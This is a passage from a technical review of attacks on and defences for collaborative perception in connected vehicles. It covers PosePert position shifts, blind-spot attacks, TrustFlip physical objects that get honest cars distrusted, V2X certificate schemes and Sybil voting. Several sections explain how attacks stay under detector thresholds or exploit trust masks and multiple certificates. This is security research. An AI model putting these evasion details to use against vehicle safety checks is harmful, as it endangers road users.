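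A trust score that combines evidence from many objects can stay high even if one of them is invented, which may explain why MATE did poorly despite its success in the earlier case studies. Suppose a car correctly reports 20 objects, each with a trust of 0.9, and invents one with a trust of 0.1. With equal weights, the average is 0.86, compared with 0.9 for a car that reports only the real objects. Giving negative evidence more weight would widen the gap, but it would also penalize honest cars more for ordinary errors. The paper proposes another Bayesian estimator, SABER, for these selective attacks.

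An attack that moves a real object slightly is even harder to detect this way. When Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack in 2026, ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5% of cases. LUCIA's trust score fell on average from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to reduce the attacker's influence.

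## Small position errors that pass the checks

An insider can endanger the ego vehicle by making a real car nearby appear slightly out of position, without inventing or deleting any objects. PosePert, presented by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, does this in intermediate fusion by altering the insider's feature map. Over several frames, position errors of up to half a metre can make a car in the next lane seem to cut in, causing the ego vehicle to brake. They can also make a car that partly blocks the lane seem to be out of the way.

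### Why half a metre sets off no alarm

CAD raises an alarm when a detected box and the shared map of free ground conflict over a large enough area. A false car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide on an empty road covers 8 square metres of free ground, far above the threshold of about 2.7. If the attacker instead shifts the box of a real car that size sideways by 0.5 metres, the box covers a strip of only 2 square metres of free ground and leaves an equal strip of occupied ground uncovered on the other side. Neither strip is large enough to raise an alarm.

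At this threshold, the attacker could move the car up to 0.67 metres sideways or 1.35 metres lengthwise. But CAD's threshold can vary. Zhang and colleagues use 2.7 square metres to explain the weakness, while their appendix gives 1.7 for the experiments. *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the attack, puts it at about 0.8. With a perfect map, a threshold of 1.7 would expose the half-metre shift, and 0.8 would expose any sideways shift of more than 20 centimetres.

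Real maps have gaps, so CAD can underestimate a conflict. Detectors also misplace boxes when there is no attack. In the 2026 tests, 5% of normal cases exceeded the threshold, so lowering it to catch smaller shifts would cause more false alarms.

Defences that match boxes have the same problem. After a half-metre sideways shift, the old and new boxes overlap on 6 of the 10 square metres they cover together, an IoU of 0.6, so ROBOSAC and MATE treat them as the same car.

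Comparing feature maps fails for another reason. The maps in these tests had 704 by 200 cells, or about 140,000, and each cell covered a square 0.4 metres wide. A car of 4 by 2 metres covers 50 cells, less than 0.04% of the map. Suppose two honest maps normally differ by 1 unit per cell, and the attacker's map differs by 3 units in those 50 cells. The total difference rises from 140,800 to 140,900, an increase of 0.07%. LUCIA measures the difference over the whole map, so it hardly notices the attack. (Elsewhere the paper puts the altered area at about 400 cells, which is still less than 0.3%.)

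### Moving a car that the victim can see

Moving a box a short distance takes more precision than adding or removing one. If the attacker tries to delete the car at its true position and add it at the new one, the two changes conflict where the boxes overlap. The honest vehicles also keep sending features of the car at its true position.

PosePert starts from simulated LiDAR points of a car at the false position and computes features $f_{\text{shifted}}$ from them. In the area around the car, the attacker then sends

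$$f' = \beta f_{\text{shifted}} + c,$$

where $\beta$ amplifies the false features and $c$ is a limited correction from a small neural network. With $\beta = 1$, the features are about as strong as those of a real car, and several honest vehicles can outweigh them. Values of 2 or 3 let the false position win on most of the networks tested, but higher values distort the box. The whole calculation took 36 milliseconds and used no feature maps from other vehicles in the same frame.

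Zhang and colleagues first tested attacks on single frames. They used 300 cases from OPV2V, the simulated dataset from the earlier attacks, and 200 from V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. The attacker tried to shift a car's detected box by 0.5 to 2 metres in a random direction and turn it slightly. An attack succeeded if the resulting box had an IoU above 0.5 with the box the attacker wanted. Each defence had a false positive rate of 5%.

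| Fusion model and data | Attack succeeded | CAD detected | LUCIA detected | MADE detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 75.0% | 50.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 94.0% | 46.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 93.3% | 72.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 76.0% | 21.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

A fourth model, HEAL, lets vehicles with different networks share features. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker and the victim had different networks (87.5% of cases) than when they had the same one (73.3%), so using a mixture of networks gave no protection.

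The success rates include some cases that needed no attack. A box that doesn't move still has an IoU of 0.6 with a target half a metre to its side. An older optimization method met the success criterion in 9 to 15% of the OPV2V cases, even though on average it moved the boxes no closer to their targets.

The paper's claim that existing defences detect fewer than 13% of attacks applies to the driving tests, in which the attacker never shifts a car by more than 0.5 metres per frame. CAD detected at most 13.1% of those attacks, and LUCIA and MADE at most 8.5%. CAD detected a much larger share in the single-frame tests.

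### From half a metre to hard braking

A driving system tracks each car over successive frames, estimates its speed and predicts its path. Suppose the attacker makes a car in the next lane appear too close to the ego vehicle, by 0.17 metres in one frame, 0.33 in the next and 0.5 in the third. At ten frames a second, the car seems to drift sideways at 1.7 metres a second. Over a two-second prediction, that comes to more than 3 metres, about the width of a lane. Tracking software smooths its estimates, so the effect is often smaller.

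Zhang and colleagues ran three-frame attacks on 102 simulated scenes from OPV2V and 45 real scenes from V2X-Real, all with another car near the victim. They called the result dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, which they expect to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19 to 50% of the OPV2V scenes, depending on the fusion model and how the attacker planned the shifts, but in only 7 to 11% of the V2X-Real scenes. The abstract's figure of up to 50% comes from the simulated data. The 2026 results don't include a no-attack rate, but Zhang and Mao had found one of 6.5% in their own OPV2V scenes, so the effect on real recordings may be small.

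The team then repeated the attack in CARLA, where the victim's software controlled a simulated car and could react. In 12 runs, the attacker made a car in the next lane appear closer to the victim, whose road was clear. The victim braked needlessly in 9 of them (75%). On average, the attack slowed it by 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In another 10 runs, a stopped car stuck out into the victim's lane, and the attacker made it appear farther from the victim. The victim braked late in 4 of these (40%), and the appendix describes two collisions, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

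With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 43 to 95% for needless braking and 12 to 74% for late braking. The attacker was also the victim's only collaborator, so no honest neighbour sent features of the car at its true position. In the OPV2V tests, though, the attack was only slightly less accurate with three honest vehicles than with one.

Some attacks failed even though the false box passed every check. In one case, a car crossing at a right angle still seemed to be crossing, because the small shift hardly changed its predicted path. In another, the tracker smoothed out almost all of the shift. The attacker therefore needs a suitable car close to the victim, and the attack may still fail.

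Like the earlier attacks on intermediate fusion, PosePert assumes that the attacker knows the shared perception network. Lin and colleagues argue in the supplement to *Pretend Benign* (2025) that this is realistic even when vehicles have different networks, because those vehicles need a trained alignment to share features at all. The attacker does not need to know the victim's tracking and prediction software. When the attacker planned its shifts with one prediction program and the victim used another, 38 to 50% of the OPV2V scenes still became dangerous. But the attack assumes a modular driving system, with separate programs for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues did not test systems in which a single network does all four tasks.

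In late fusion, the attacker only has to send a shifted box with a high confidence score. Zhang and Mao made cars appear 1 metre away from their true positions in all 300 attempts, with an average IoU of 0.95 between the detected and intended boxes. In their driving scenes, they kept the planned conflict below CAD's threshold. CAD detected 4.5% of the late-fusion attacks, while the share of dangerous scenes rose from 6.5% to 38.3%.

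### Large errors in blind spots

*Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack that He and colleagues later used to test GLST. To avoid being caught, the attack leaves the ego vehicle's confident detections mostly intact and puts errors where the ego vehicle cannot check them. It suppresses real objects that the ego vehicle detects weakly or not at all, and strengthens weak detections that are probably false. It also adds objects on empty ground, preferably close to the attacker and far from the ego vehicle.

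This hides very large errors from defences that check for agreement. The follow-up to *Pretend Benign*, *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, reports that the attack lowered AP on OPV2V from 91 to 53. The ROBOSAC defence accepted the attacker every time, although it rejected every attempt by a standard attack. On V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two real cars, it accepted the attacker in 98.5% of cases.

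The original attack took about 5 seconds to prepare one message in the OPV2V test, while a faster version took 54 milliseconds. The attacker needs to know what the ego vehicle sees poorly. With access to the ego vehicle's shared features, the faster version got past FLD, another defence that compares features, in 97.6% of cases. With only the attacker's own features and the vehicles' relative positions, it got past FLD in 37.3% of cases.

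Zhang and colleagues argue that such errors rarely affect driving, because blind spots tend to be far from the victim. In the scene they show, the nearest error is more than 20 metres away. This is a reasonable criticism of judging an attack by AP, but one scene can't establish how far away blind spots usually are. The pedestrian behind the parked van may be only a few metres from the ego vehicle. In the Mcity recordings, a false car in a blind spot made Apollo stop.

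Pretend Benign can make large errors because the ego vehicle has little data of its own to check them against, but many of these errors may not affect its driving. PosePert targets a car that the ego vehicle can see and that does affect its driving, so each error has to be small, and the attacker relies on the tracker and predictor to magnify it.

A defence against Pretend Benign may miss PosePert. In one OPV2V test, STTrust, the history-based defence from the follow-up paper, rejected at least 95% of messages from Pretend Benign and its variants, but accepted only about 70% of honest messages. Without the collaborators' histories, it accepted at least 94% of honest messages but rejected only 38 to 80% of attacks. The paper reports no test against PosePert. STTrust corrects for each object's movement before comparing frames, so it would probably treat a small false shift as ordinary motion.

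### PoseGuard: checking one object at a time

PoseGuard, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose against PosePert, compares features only around individual objects, so the rest of the map doesn't dilute the difference. In the earlier example with 50 altered cells, the difference rose by 0.07% over the whole map but tripled within those cells.

The ego vehicle first picks out the objects that could affect its driving. It can do this by shifting each box about half a metre in its own software and testing whether the predicted paths would then conflict. For each of these objects, it compares the box from the shared data with the box from its own sensors alone. If the two differ, it measures how much the vehicles' feature maps differ around the object, and raises an alarm if that difference is larger than in 95% of normal cases. The check adds less than 5 milliseconds.

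PoseGuard detected 58 to 84% of attacks in OPV2V driving scenes, with a 5% false positive rate. On V2X-Real, which contains real recordings, it detected 49 to 53%. A half-metre shift is little more than the width of one cell, so some attacks change the features very little. PoseGuard still raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs.

The single-frame results show what it mainly responds to. Without the learned correction, the attack gave these results with and without amplification:

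| Fusion model and data | Success, no amplification | PoseGuard detected | Success, amplified | PoseGuard detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 41.7% | 9.3% | 59.3% | 82.3% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 67.7% | 15.0% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 62.0% | 10.0% | 77.3% | 85.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 58.0% | 9.0% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

PoseGuard detects the amplification much more reliably than the false position. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the attacker's trade-off between a stronger attack and a less visible one. On OPV2V, giving up amplification does weaken the attack, by 15 to 23 percentage points. On V2X-Real, it weakens the attack by only 1 point and lowers PoseGuard's detection rate from 68% to 9%.

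The paper is also unclear about how PoseGuard compares features. According to the design section, PoseGuard first rescales each vehicle's features to the same overall size, which would remove much of the effect of amplification. But the results section describes a comparison of raw features, and its explanation of the high detection rates makes sense only if the features are not rescaled.

Zhang and colleagues varied the amplification and the size of the correction, but they did not test an attacker that adapts to PoseGuard, such as one that trains the correction network to keep PoseGuard's score low while moving the box. They also report no driving tests of the unamplified attack, so it is unknown how often it could cause braking or a collision. They say that PoseGuard reduces the attack's success but is "not an assured cure".

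The single-frame tests also skipped PoseGuard's first two steps, on the assumption that the shifted car had passed them. The second step could miss a small shift if the ego vehicle treats two boxes half a metre apart as agreeing. The paper doesn't give the thresholds for this step or specify what the car should do after an alarm. Because PoseGuard needs feature maps, it cannot check the finished boxes in ETSI's and SAE International's messages.

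For a car in plain view, the ego vehicle could ignore outside data and use the position from its own sensors. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but say that deciding reliably when those sensors are good enough is still an open problem. The rule would stop PosePert from moving a clearly visible car, but it would not prevent Pretend Benign's errors in blind spots. It would also keep neighbours from correcting a spoofed LiDAR.

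## An object that makes an honest vehicle look dishonest

CAD, MATE and the other consistency checks all treat a vehicle that contradicts its neighbours as a likely attacker. But honest vehicles can also disagree, because they see the same object from different sides. In May 2026, Yutong Liu, Chenyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* that an attacker can cause such a disagreement on purpose. Their attack, TrustFlip, needs no compromised vehicle and no false message. The attacker puts a physical object on the road that most vehicles detect but one honest vehicle, the victim, does not. The defence then penalizes the victim. (Liu's co-authors include the lead authors of CAD and LUCIA, so the paper is partly a critique of their own work.)

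The same mistake can happen without an attacker. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) warned that other vehicles might report a vehicle as malicious because its sensors had missed something. Laser beams reflecting off glass facades and wet roads in ordinary driving can also make honest vehicles' sensor data conflict. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), telling these reflections apart from deliberate mirror attacks is still an open research question.

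### From one missed object to a missed pedestrian

Suppose car B is driving behind a vehicle that is towing an adversarial object. Car A, the ego vehicle, is in the next lane, and a roadside unit covers the street from the kerb. A and the roadside unit detect the object from the side, but B's detector misses it from directly behind. B's message covers that stretch of road without listing an object, which contradicts the other two sources. A's defence attributes the contradiction to B and stops using B's data. If a pedestrian then steps out between parked cars where only B can see her, A ignores B's correct report.

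For this to work, the object has to satisfy a condition on viewing angles. Let $D(\theta)$ be 1 if a vehicle's detector finds the object from angle $\theta$ and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants

$$D(\theta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta_v, \\ 1 & \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta_n, \end{cases}$$

where $\Theta_v$ contains the victim's angles and $\Theta_n$ the other vehicles' angles. In the experiments, $\Theta_v$ was a 5-degree cone behind the object. If that is the cone's full width, it is about 1.7 metres across at a distance of 20 metres, so the victim has to be almost exactly behind the object.

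The disagreement must also lead to the wrong attribution. If $\Phi$ is the defence's suspicion score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold, the attacker needs

$$\Phi(\text{victim}) \ge \tau > \Phi(\text{any other vehicle}).$$

This doesn't always take a majority. Many defences use the ego vehicle's own data as the reference, so a single vehicle with a good view of the object can be enough if it is running the check.

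In the earlier MATE example, car P lost trust because it reported a pedestrian and cars Q and R didn't. If Q and R instead report an object and P doesn't, P's trust falls by the same amount, from 0.80 to 0.74. The update is the same whether P is lying or its detector has missed the object, because P's message doesn't show which happened.

### Why one shape can do both

A LiDAR records only the surfaces that face it, so vehicles on different sides of an object base their detections on largely different points. Liu and colleagues used this to design three kinds of object. One is a car body with an altered rear. Another is an ordinary car with a small attachment that disguises its outline from behind but leaves its sides visible. The third is an open shape that lets laser beams from behind pass through and hit the road, while beams from the side hit something about the size of a car.

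The two goals conflict wherever vehicles on different sides can see the same surface. Optimizing a plain box for both goals produced an object that the victim missed 73% of the time, but that the other vehicles detected only 37% of the time. The three designs reduce this conflict because each starts from a shape that already meets one of the goals.

In earlier physical attacks, the only goal was a detection error. For instance, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) hides a car from a detector by placing an object on the car's roof. TrustFlip uses the detection error to change which vehicle the defence trusts.

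To design the object, the attacker needs full knowledge of the perception network, the defence and its thresholds. For LUCIA and MADE, Liu and colleagues optimized the shape directly against the defence's scores. For CAD and MATE, they only needed to create the difference in detection. On the road, the attacker needs the street layout and the vehicles' approximate positions, but no access to V2X messages. The paper reports no results for an object designed on one network and used against another, so it is unclear how much a less informed attacker could achieve.

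### How often the victim missed the object

The main test used 430 short scenarios from OPV2V, each with two to five connected vehicles. The researchers picked a victim at random and replaced an ordinary vehicle within 40 metres with the adversarial object. They also inserted simulated LiDAR points from the object into real recordings from V2X-Real, which has five collaborating vehicles and roadside units.

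With the PointPillars detector and each vehicle using only its own sensors, the results were:

| Object | Victim missed it, OPV2V | Others detected it, OPV2V | Victim missed it, V2X-Real | Others detected it, V2X-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9.2% | 74.6% | 33.3% | 72.5% |
| Altered car | 90.8% | 61.4% | 78.0% | 62.9% |
| Car with attachment | 27.7% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 72.1% |
| Open shape | 60.6% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

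The altered car comes closest to the condition, though the other vehicles also missed it more often than they missed an ordinary car. The attachment's effect depends on the detector. It hardly affected PointPillars on the real recordings, but a victim using PIXOR missed the car in 89.6% of OPV2V frames.

### How the defences responded

Liu and colleagues tested four defences with four perception models. PIXOR and PointPillars used late fusion, while Attentive Fusion (the AttFusion of earlier tables) and Where2comm used intermediate fusion. The table gives the share of OPV2V cases that met the paper's criterion for success, first with an ordinary car and then with the most effective object:

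| Defence | Perception model | Ordinary car | Most effective object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | PIXOR | 19.7% | 42.9% (all three) |
| MATE | PointPillars | 12.9% | 87.8% (altered car) |
| CAD | PIXOR | not given | 47.7% (open shape) |
| CAD | PointPillars | not given | 50.8% (open shape) |
| LUCIA | Attentive Fusion | 31.7% | 39.1% (open shape) |
| LUCIA | Where2comm | 36.6% | 57.5% (open shape) |
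| MADE | Attentive Fusion | 9.9% | 52.1% (altered car) |
| MADE | Where2comm | 9.9% | 46.0% (altered car) |

The abstract's figure of up to 87.76% comes from MATE with PointPillars. The ordinary-car column matters as much, because these defences penalized the victim in 10 to 37% of cases even without an attack. On V2X-Real, the altered car raised MATE's rate from 27.8% to 55.2% and MADE's from 9.3% to 44.4%. MATE's increase was smaller there partly because noisy real data interrupted its tracking of the object and caused more mistakes without an attack.

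*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, a later paper by the same four authors, helps explain MATE's high rate. In that paper's late-fusion tests, MATE flagged 97.2% of attackers that left one real object out of their messages, but only 11.4% of those that invented one. A TrustFlip victim also sends a message with one real object missing.

An honest car can get a low MATE score, because Hallyburton and Pajic define trust as a mixture of competence and integrity. Missing a large object nearby is a real failure of competence. But the score applies to everything the car sends, so one mistake also reduces the influence of its correct reports.

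A test counted as a success when CAD reported a conflict at the object's location, whether or not it identified the victim as the attacker, so the CAD results don't measure false attribution directly. The ego vehicle would identify the attacker using CAD's rule that its own map is correct. Car A would therefore treat B as the attacker if A ran the check, and B would treat every neighbour that correctly reports the object as an attacker if B ran it. Liu and colleagues tested only the open shape against CAD, because the other two shapes still reflect enough light for the victim's map to mark the ground as occupied.

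LUCIA reacted weakly even at its finest setting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the processing that turns LiDAR points into the features LUCIA compares, which reduces the difference between the vehicles. Even when they replaced all of the victim's points on the object with points on the road, the level of suspicion LUCIA assigned rose only moderately. The open shape worked better with Where2comm, which leaves out much of the background, so the object makes up a larger share of the compared features.

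In a separate analysis, ROBOSAC rarely excluded the victim at any threshold the researchers tried. It resists TrustFlip because it is insensitive to a single object, which also lets insiders go undetected, so this resistance doesn't show that it can identify the right culprit.

### What the collaboration lost

The largest drop in average precision (AP) was 6.0 points, from 80.8 to 74.8, with LUCIA and Attentive Fusion. In that test, however, the share of cases where LUCIA cut the victim's weight below 10% rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Smaller reductions may have contributed, since LUCIA adjusts weights continuously. MADE with Attentive Fusion is a clearer example of the attack lowering AP by getting the victim excluded. MADE excluded the victim much more often, and AP fell from 87.4 to 81.6.

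Excluding the victim from every frame of ordinary scenes, with no adversarial object, lowered AP by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception model. Liu and colleagues treat this as the largest average drop that trust poisoning could cause. An attacker can do more damage by choosing when to attack. In groups of 50 scenarios selected because disagreement was strong or because there was much that only the victim could see, the victim was penalized in up to 91% of cases and AP fell by up to 13 points.

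These figures cover whole scenes, so they don't measure how often the lost object mattered for driving. Losing B's report might barely change AP even if B was the only vehicle that could see the pedestrian. The paper includes no driving simulation, so it doesn't show whether any of these exclusions would cause a collision.

### What the prototypes showed

The researchers built full-size versions of the open shape and the attachment and scanned them on a closed road. PointPillars missed both objects from behind and detected them from the side, as intended. The shapes had not yet been optimized, and nothing was moving during the scans. The team didn't run any defence on the recordings, so the physical tests confirm the difference in detection but not that a defence would blame an honest vehicle.

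They also 3D-printed the original and optimized versions of all three designs at 1:35 scale. The prints show that a printer can produce the optimized shapes, and scans from behind gave the expected patterns of points. The altered car, which caused the 87.76% result, has been built only at this scale.

Such an object can still work when vehicles are moving. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object that a moving car's LiDAR detector missed in all 36 recorded frames. TrustFlip is harder because the object must stay hidden from one moving vehicle while at least one other detects it. In simulation, random errors of up to 10 degrees in the object's heading hardly affected the altered car, which still made MATE penalize the victim in 85.7% of cases. For the open shape, the rate fell from 66.7% to 46.9% because turning it exposes its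 sides to the victim.

### Sensitivity and false attribution

Liu and colleagues describe a "sensitivity-attribution dilemma". A defence that reacts to a disagreement about one object can catch an insider that falsifies that object, but it can also penalize an honest vehicle that sees the object differently. Averaging over more data protects the honest vehicle but misses more attacks. For example, when the researchers made LUCIA average features over larger areas, TrustFlip succeeded less often, but only because the averaging removed the local differences LUCIA needs to detect fabrication.

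Making MATE stricter also causes it to flag more honest vehicles, even without TrustFlip. In the late-fusion tests in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, quadrupling the extra weight on negative evidence raised the share of object-inventing attackers that were flagged from 11.4% to 35.6%, but it also raised the share of honest vehicles flagged from 10.1% to 32.0%.

A defence can also be sensitive to one kind of disagreement and not to another. MATE reacts strongly to a missing object, but it failed to detect nearly all of the small position shifts that Zhang and colleagues tested. The same defence could therefore exclude an honest vehicle over a missing object and accept a dishonest one that shifts positions slightly.

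SABER, the estimator the same four authors proposed in October 2026, reduces ordinary false alarms but may be especially vulnerable to TrustFlip. It keeps a separate score for each suspicious vehicle-object pair, and the lowest score caps the vehicle's overall trust, so correct reports about other objects can't offset a bad one. SABER flagged 90.3% of late-fusion attackers that left out one object, but only 3.5% of honest vehicles.

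It achieves this partly because honest vehicles' detection errors tend to be brief and involve distant objects, while a dangerous attack affects a nearby object for many frames. But a TrustFlip victim also misses a nearby object for many frames, and other vehicles confirm that the object is there, so the victim looks like an attacker by SABER's criteria. The paper reports no test against TrustFlip.

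In the TrustFlip experiments, honest vehicles weren't excluded for long. CAD, LUCIA and MADE make a new decision in every frame, and MATE used a ten-frame window. STTrust, the history-based defence in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, can blacklist a collaborator. A wrongly blamed vehicle could therefore stay excluded after its encounter with the object, though nobody seems to have tested this.

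### TrustReflect: leaving disputed ground out of the score

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, TrustReflect, that lets a vehicle declare part of its own data uncertain. The vehicle runs the defence's check on its own output, marks any suspicious region in a "trust mask", and sends the mask with its data. Other vehicles then leave that region out when they calculate the sender's trust. In the street example, B would mark the ground around the towed object as uncertain, and A could keep using B's report of the pedestrian.

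TrustReflect needs no retraining, only one extra field in the V2X message. It cut the attack's success rate by 35 to 100% in relative terms, though the largest reduction in the results table is 99%. Some of the OPV2V results were:

| Defence and perception model | Object | Without TrustReflect | With TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars | Altered car | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| CAD, PointPillars | Open shape | 50.8% | 0.5% |
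| LUCIA, Where2comm | Open shape | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| MADE, Attentive Fusion | Altered car | 52.1% | 9.2% |

MATE still penalized the victim three times as often as with an ordinary car, for which the rate with TrustReflect was 9.5%.

The CAD result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the test. According to the appendix, the victim activates its mask only after it has disagreed with the majority for two frames in a row. Each test lasts ten frames, so the first two should still count as successes for the attack. A rate of 0.5% seems possible only if the calculation leaves them out or CAD uses a different procedure. The two-frame rule also means that B needs the other vehicles' data to detect the problem, since its own scan may show an empty road.

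TrustReflect didn't always recover the lost accuracy, even when it restored trust. With MADE and the altered car, it reduced exclusions to about the ordinary level but recovered only 1.7 of the 5.8 AP points lost. Most of that loss probably came from the object's direct effect on detection, not from excluding the victim. With LUCIA and Attentive Fusion, TrustReflect recovered 5.9 of the 6.0 points lost, but it also raised AP by 2.1 points when there was no attack.

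### What an insider could do with the mask

An insider could use the same mask to avoid a trust penalty for false data. Liu and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help the insider, because the receiver also excludes the masked data from fusion. Later, they acknowledge that an insider could mask the regions it has manipulated and keep its trust score, but they place this outside their threat model and didn't test it.

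The paper's argument works for an invented object if the receiver discards everything the sender reports in the masked region. But its instructions for the four defences only cover leaving the region out of the consistency checks and trust scores, not removing it from the fused data. If a receiver skipped the check but still used the data, an insider could put a phantom car in the masked region without losing trust.

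With intermediate fusion, false features just outside the mask might still affect detections inside it, because later layers of the network mix neighbouring cells. The paper doesn't examine how wide a margin the receiver would have to discard.

A vehicle can still omit objects even if the receiver discards all the masked data. An insider that sees a pedestrian can mask the ground around her and leave her out of its report without a penalty. As with other omissions, the harm is limited if the receiver treats that ground as unknown, but the receiver still loses a warning that an honest vehicle would have sent. The threat model in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* also excludes vehicles that withhold an object this way, by falsely declaring it outside their field of view.

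The mask could do more harm if it also removed honest vehicles' data from the check. With CAD, an insider can already make ground that honest vehicles have mapped unknown by contradicting their maps, but this raises a conflict alarm. CAD ignores masked cells, but the paper does not make clear whether it ignores them in every vehicle's map or only in the sender's. If it ignores them in every map, an insider could disable the check at a chosen place without raising that alarm. To prevent this, the receiver would have to apply each mask only to the data of the vehicle that sent it. Limiting the total masked area would help less, since hiding a pedestrian takes less than a square metre.

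## What a valid certificate proves, and one attacker with many identities

A receiver has to know which messages come from the same vehicle to apply a trust mask only to the vehicle that sent it. Voting and trust scores depend on this too, because they count each sender once. But a car can identify its neighbours only by the certificates attached to their messages, and every car holds many certificates to prevent tracking.

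### From the factory to a signed message

Suppose the second car at the crosswalk is in Europe and is about to report the pedestrian. Its certificates must follow the certificate policy for European V2X systems in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019).

The manufacturer gives the car a unique identifier and a private and a public cryptographic key. It registers the identifier and the public key with an enrolment authority, which checks that the manufacturer is a real organisation and that this model of V2X unit meets the compliance criteria. The car then signs a request with its private key and receives an enrolment credential, its long-term identity in the system.

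The car uses this credential only to request authorisation tickets, which are short-lived certificates without a name. If it signed road messages with the credential, anyone with a few receivers could follow it, a problem that Füreder (2025), of the traffic-equipment firm Yunex, illustrates with his own drive to the office. The car sends its requests to a separate authorisation authority, which isn't supposed to learn the car's identity. That authority forwards the signature on each request to the enrolment authority, which checks the signature, the car's status and the requested permissions. If these checks pass, the authorisation authority issues the ticket.

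To send its object message, the car signs it with the private key that belongs to one of its tickets. The format comes from IEEE 1609.2, the American standard on which ETSI bases its own. If $k$ is the private key, $K$ the matching public key in the ticket and $m$ the message, the sender computes a signature $\sigma$ and the receiver tests it:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}(k, m), \qquad \operatorname{Verify}(K, m, \sigma) = \text{true?}$$

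If anyone changes even one bit of $m$ in transit, the test fails. The receiver must also check the ticket by following the chain of signatures from the ticket to the authorisation authority, then to a root authority on a published trust list. *Interoperability test specifications for security* covers the main ways this check can fail, including a certificate for another region, an invalid validity period, a revoked authority and an unknown root.

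An insider changes the data before signing, so a false $m$ passes this test just as a true one does. The test uses only the key, the message and the signature, so it doesn't check whether the message matches what is actually on the road.

A valid certificate still excludes many attackers. A stranger with a radio can't produce an acceptable signature. A ticket also lists the message types and special privileges its holder may use, which can stop an ordinary car from posing as an emergency vehicle. But the enrolment authority approved a model of V2X unit when the manufacturer registered it. That approval is no evidence that a particular unit still runs the approved software or that its sensors work.

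### The American and European schemes

The American scheme, the Security Credential Management System, also gives each car a long-term certificate and a supply of anonymous ones. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design as somewhat similar to the European one. This table lists the number of certificates usually cited for each scheme, but a particular deployment may allow fewer.

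| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate that signs road messages | Pseudonym certificate | Authorisation ticket |
| Valid at once | 20, for one week | Up to 100, each for at most one week |
| Who endorses root authorities | A group of electors | The manager of the European trust list |
| Who can link one car's certificates | Two linkage authorities, together with other bodies | Enrolment and authorisation authorities together |
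| Main way to exclude one car | A revocation list sent to other vehicles | Refusal of new tickets |

At 20 certificates a week, a car needs 1,040 a year. The American design allows for 300 million vehicles, which would need about 312 billion a year. According to the 2018 paper, the largest existing certificate system, for bank cards, issued fewer than ten billion.

These numbers make revocation difficult, since a list naming every certificate of one car for a year would need 1,040 entries. The American design shortens this to a single entry with a number called a linkage value, which each certificate contains. For certificate $j$ in week $i$, it is

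$$v_{ij} = p_{ij} \oplus q_{ij},$$

where $p$ comes from one linkage authority, $q$ comes from the other, and $\oplus$ compares them bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. If $p$ is 1011 and $q$ is 0110, the certificate contains 1101. Each authority calculates its numbers from a secret seed for that car, so neither can recognise the car's certificates alone. To revoke the car, the system publishes both seeds for the current week. Every receiver can then calculate the car's linkage values for this week and all later ones, but not for earlier weeks, so its past journeys stay private.

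5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) lists the linkage authority, the misbehaviour authority and the signer of the revocation list as separate roles. The European policy also separates duties between the enrolment authority, which knows the car's identity, and the authorisation authority, which issues the tickets without learning it. Linking a car's tickets to each other and to the car should therefore require both authorities' records.

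Under either scheme, the ego vehicle can't tell whether two certificates belong to the same car unless the system has revoked them. This is deliberate, because any receiver that could link a car's certificates could also track the car.

### One car with three votes

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several participants. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a van, out of the ego vehicle's sight. Honest cars P and Q see her and report her. The attacker's car reports three times that the ground behind the van is free, signing each object message with a different valid ticket.

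The ego vehicle receives five correctly signed messages that appear to come from five cars. Three report free ground and two report a pedestrian, so a majority vote wrongly concludes that the ground is free. All three false reports came from one attacker's car. If the ego vehicle had known this, the honest cars would have won by two votes to one. With 20 certificates, one car can outvote 19 honest ones, and with 100 it can outvote 99. Few street corners have that many cars with a view of the same spot.

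Trust scores help only if the honest cars have kept their reputations. Suppose P and Q have earned trust scores of 0.8, and the attacker's three identities are new, with scores of 0.5. Under MATE's rules, the reports from P and Q add 1.6 in favour of the pedestrian, and the three false messages add 1.5 against her. Both totals start at 1, so her score is 2.6/5.1, or 0.51, and the honest cars barely win. But P and Q also change certificates for privacy. If they have just done so and their trust scores have reset to 0.5, her score is 2/4.5, or 0.44, and the attacker wins.

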